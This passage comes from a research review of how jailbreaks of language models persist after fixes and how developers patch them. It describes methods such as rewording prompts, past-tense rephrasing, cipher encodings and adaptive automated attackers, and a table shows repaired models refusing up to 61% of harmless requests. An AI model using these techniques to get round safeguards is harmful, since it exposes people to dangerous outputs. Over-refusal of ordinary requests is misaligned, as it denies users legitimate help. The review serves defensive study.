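- A prompt from a new family works. The repair may have stopped its own family completely and simply not extended to others.

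### Old prompts in circulation

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 accounts kept improving theirs for more than 100 days.

Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. That is a long time for a public attack to stay online, but it doesn't show how long the prompt worked on each successive version of the models. The success rates also overstate the danger. Across the six models in the study, the attacks succeeded most often on political lobbying and legal opinions, where many answers would do little harm.

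About 71% of the jailbreak prompts worked less than 10% of the time on the version of ChatGPT released on November 6, 2023. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. They couldn't tell whether OpenAI had retrained the model or put a filter in front of the old one.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly a defense goes out of date. They trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless requests from early 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. That increase would be serious for a company that handles millions of requests, but the detector still caught more than 94% of the later attacks, so most of them must have resembled the early ones.

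The dataset itself may account for some of that resemblance. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks come from just 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on prompts. Piet and colleagues had no record of how often people used each template, so they simulated it. On any day, the chance of drawing template i is

φᵢ / (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ)

For a simulated novice, φ is the template's net votes so far, and for a simulated experienced user it is the rate at which the template is gaining votes. Half of the draws simulate novices and half simulate experienced users. Suppose an old template has 900 votes and gains 1 a day, while a new one has 100 votes and gains 9 a day. Novices pick the old one 90% of the time and experienced users 10% of the time, so the old template makes up half of the sample. It keeps that share whether or not it still works, unless users return to the site to vote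 it down.

The later templates may also not have been new. Piet and colleagues date each template to the day it received the most votes, but Shen and colleagues, who collected 79 prompts from the same site, report that the site stopped updating after May 2023. If so, the templates that "appeared" in the second half of the year were older prompts that became popular late, and that part of the drift reflects changes in popularity more than the invention of new prompts. The remaining 900 jailbreaks came from other sources and don't have this problem.

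Piet and colleagues also retrained the detector every week on its own predictions. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, the detector that wasn't retrained caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and the retrained one caught 99.7%, the same share as when people supplied the labels. This worked because the attacks changed gradually. Each template also appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful question each time, so a detector that recognizes a few copies can learn to recognize the rest from them.

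Weekly self-training handled variants well, but the researchers expected it to fail against a completely new kind of attack, so they built a second system that doesn't rely on resemblance to known attacks. It takes a suspicious prompt, replaces the harmful question with ten others, and checks whether a model answers those too. This system was worse on ordinary jailbreaks, missing 4.1% of them, but better at detecting the optimized suffixes of GCG and AutoDAN, which were not in the training data.

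### A few changed words

Shen and colleagues tested variants of jailbreak prompts on the repaired ChatGPT. Their most effective prompts still worked 47.7% of the time. Changing 1% of the words raised the rate to 51.7%, changing 5% raised it to 77.8%, and changing 10%, a few dozen words in a jailbreak of average length, raised it to 85.7%. Whatever OpenAI had added seems to have depended heavily on exact wording, so it stopped most of the known prompts but not the families they belonged to.

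Later models had a similar weakness that needed no elaborate prompt. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model rephrase 100 harmful requests as questions about the past and, separately, about the future. For each tense, they tried 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if any version got a harmful answer. These are the success rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4. R2D2 is the version of Zephyr-7B trained on optimized suffixes.

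| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

Repeated attempts only partly explain the 88% success rate of past-tense requests on GPT-4o after 20 attempts, because a single past-tense version already worked on 57% of the requests. The rate also depends on the judge, and one based on Llama 3 put it at 65%. R2D2's result suggests that training on suffixes gives little protection against a change of tense, but without figures for the original Zephyr, we can't tell whether it gave any.

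Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried old suffixes that other researchers had optimized on Vicuna. According to the Llama 3 judge, these worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. They conclude that developers can patch known attacks in later models while the models remain vulnerable to new ones. That may well be right, but the suffixes could also have failed on GPT-4o without any patch, because they may have suited GPT-3.5 Turbo in particular. Vicuna learned from conversations with ChatGPT, and Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer better between two models when one has learned to imitate the other.

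### A small repair for the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the harmful requests and paired each with a short refusal. They trained the model on these pairs through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, keeping the number of refusals fixed and varying how many ordinary conversations they mixed in. They then tested the model on the other 50 requests. The last column gives the share of harmless requests on similar topics that the model refused.

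| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair needed very little data and also worked on harmful requests that were not in the training set. But the version that stopped the attack completely refused about seven times as many harmless requests as the original model, so some of the protection came from refusing more requests in general. The version with 2% refusals is more convincing, because it cut the attack's success by two thirds while over-refusal rose by only three percentage points.

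The obvious next test was to put requests in the future tense, which had worked on 25% of them with the unrepaired model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had these prompts but don't report trying them on the repaired versions. If the future-tense rate had also fallen to zero at 2% or 5% refusals, the model would have learned something about disguised requests in general, whereas a rate still at 25% would have meant it had only become more likely to refuse questions about the past.

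### Patching the filter in front of the model

Retraining a large model is slow, so companies often update a separate filter instead. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) simulated such updates for three chat models, each behind a separate guard model that screens incoming prompts. The study used six attack strategies, and in the hardest case the defender saw only one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each strategy with other harmful goals. The researchers trained the guard on these imitations and on harmless requests, and set its threshold so that it would refuse about as often as before.

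The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the kinds the guard was trained on, and by a factor of more than 15 for attacks that used an altered version of a strategy. For example, the guard was trained on requests written in a Caesar cipher or as character codes, and the altered version used Morse code. The imitations accounted for most of the improvement. Averaged over both tests, the attack success rate was 12% when the guard was trained only on repetitions of the original examples and about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of imitations.

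The range of attacks a repair stopped also depended on the training method. One alternative used a language model to write text patterns that matched the observed attacks. After one example, this method cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but it did much worse than the retrained guard on altered versions.

Peng and colleagues trained the guard on an example of each of the six strategies, so they measured protection against variants, not new families. They could have tested transfer to new families with the same data by leaving one strategy out of training at a time. The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody revised them after they failed against the new guard. The method depends on the company noticing a jailbreak soon after it happens, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that even this may be too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

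### Universal jailbreaks in every system tested

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models in partnership with their developers, has published the longest record of professional attacks on them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had examined. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests to one model, so an attacker can use it throughout a long project.

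In some cases, breaking a system had come to require more effort. The institute compared two systems released six months apart, testing both on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one, using a publicly known attack. The later one took over seven hours and required a new attack. This would fit with the developer having blocked the known attacks but not others. The institute didn't publish the new attack, so outsiders can't tell whether it belonged to a new family or was a variant of an old attack.

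The institute also does not name the two systems or say that the same company built them. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the testing team, reports that among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Much of the difference between 10 minutes and seven hours could therefore come from comparing different companies, not from progress over time. Davies also calls time a rough measure. It depends on the testers, who build better attacks each time the defenses improve, so the same number of hours in a later year implies a stronger defense.

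One of Davies's comparisons avoids these problems because it concerns a single model, which took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. If its developers had repaired a weakness shared by many jailbreaks, the other kinds of harm should also have become harder to elicit. The protection seems tied to the topic, which is unsurprising when much of it comes from monitors that check only for biology. General ability didn't help much either. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

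Testers were still finding jailbreaks in 2026. In February, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. The number of hours people need to find a jailbreak is an even poorer measure of a system's robustness once a program can do the searching. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute also found a universal jailbreak that got prohibited answers from GPT-5.5 to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test.

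*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models in June 2026, using four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three models checked every apparent success. Old, fixed disguises for a request almost never worked on either model. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revise the prompt after each failure. Either training on known disguises or a filter that recognizes them could produce this pattern.

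### How OpenAI finds the attacks it trains on

OpenAI has described how it finds attacks and retrains its models against them, mostly for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or email). The earliest account, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), covers Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to attack this agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the copy's full reasoning and actions, and revises the injection before trying again.

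This attacker discovered a new class of injection. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist it, gave that version to all Atlas users and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. It did not publish attack success rates from before and after these changes, so readers cannot tell how well they worked. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

By July 2026 the attacker was a system called GPT-Red, which trains against a group of defending models that learn at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the system broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its precursors to train every main model since GPT-5.3. An early version discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

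That is a large improvement against a named class, though "less than 10%" means some variants may still work after several rounds of training. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections overall. But GPT-Red had finished its own training by then, and OpenAI had used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In Tseng and colleagues' Go experiments, the final defender also did very well against the attackers it had trained against, then lost many games to new ones.

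*GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two sets of jailbreak tests on OpenAI's next major model. The first used fixed prompts, half of them from an attacker whose output had not been used in training. The second used attackers that adapt over several turns, which OpenAI describes as quite different from the ones it trained on. Astra did better than earlier models on both sets. OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that protect the public product, so the improvement comes from the model itself. This is the best available evidence that a retrained commercial model resists unfamiliar attackers, although different attackers can write prompts that belong to the same families.

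In OpenAI's accounts of this training, the attacks come from attacker models and human testers, and OpenAI doesn't name interpretability as a source. The Atlas attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, but that reasoning is text, not activations. OpenAI does use activations for detection. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.6, the company added classifiers that read the model's activations to recognize cyber abuse. Companies may be training on weaknesses they found inside their models without publishing it, but the public record of deployed systems contains no clear case, so it provides only indirect evidence about such training.

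### Tests built from earlier failures

Companies test each new model on jailbreaks they have already found. OpenAI did this with Astra and calls it regression testing. This is a good way to check whether an old prompt still works, but using the same prompts to compare the new model with the old one exaggerates progress.

Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, and each fails on a random 100 out of 1,000 attack prompts. If the company then tests both models on only the 100 prompts that broke the older one, the older model fails on all of them and the newer model fails on about 10. The newer model appears to be ten times as safe, although nobody trained it against any attacks.

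The same effect probably inflates some of the published gains. OpenAI acknowledges that the Astra tests use a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to break its earlier models, and that this lowers those models' scores. On the cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Training probably explains much of that difference, but the comparison would be fairer with an equal number of attacks developed against Astra.

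Figures for prompt injection suggest how much the choice of attacks matters. On OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, the share of indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so failures became about 18 times rarer. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If the attempts are independent, the chance p that a single attempt succeeds follows from

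1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.270 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.085 for Astra

This gives p of about 2.1% and 0.6%, a 3.5-fold reduction. The calculation is rough because real attempts aren't independent and the scenarios differ. Still, the gain was several times larger against OpenAI's training attacker than against outside attacks. The competition attacks also predate Astra, so even the smaller gain may be an overestimate.

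### Classifiers, changed models and attacks that nobody reports

Most tests of public products measure several defenses together. The UK institute attributes the progress it saw to better safety training, added monitoring and faster repair of reported jailbreaks, but its hours-to-break figures can't separate their effects. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5 detect a cyber request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, so someone who attacks Fable 5 with cyber requests may be testing a classifier and a different model.

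Extra layers of defense can also miss the same attacks as the model. The o1 models that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested had filters that blocked 78% of direct harmful requests but only 27% of the past-tense versions. If a company tunes its filter and its model on similar examples, the two together give less protection than their separate success rates suggest.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases of open models and found that the newer ones did not uniformly resist the removal of refusal. A new release differs from the old one in much more than its safety training, so it is hard to credit a repair for any change. To isolate the effect of a repair, a company would have to train two copies of the same release, one with the discovered attack in its training data and one without, and give both to attackers who don't know which is which. No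 company has published such a comparison.

People disagree even about what counts as a returning jailbreak. In June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and OpenAI is working on a common rating system with other companies. Until companies agree on one, counts of successful jailbreaks will depend partly on the criteria each counter uses.

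The public record also leaves out an unknown number of attacks. Some of the Discord servers that Shen and colleagues studied were invitation-only, and people with a valuable jailbreak have good reason not to post it. Companies also keep their own discoveries private. The UK AI Security Institute says that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, but doesn't describe them in enough detail for others to check whether variants still work. A jailbreak may disappear from public websites because it stopped working or because its users stopped talking about it.
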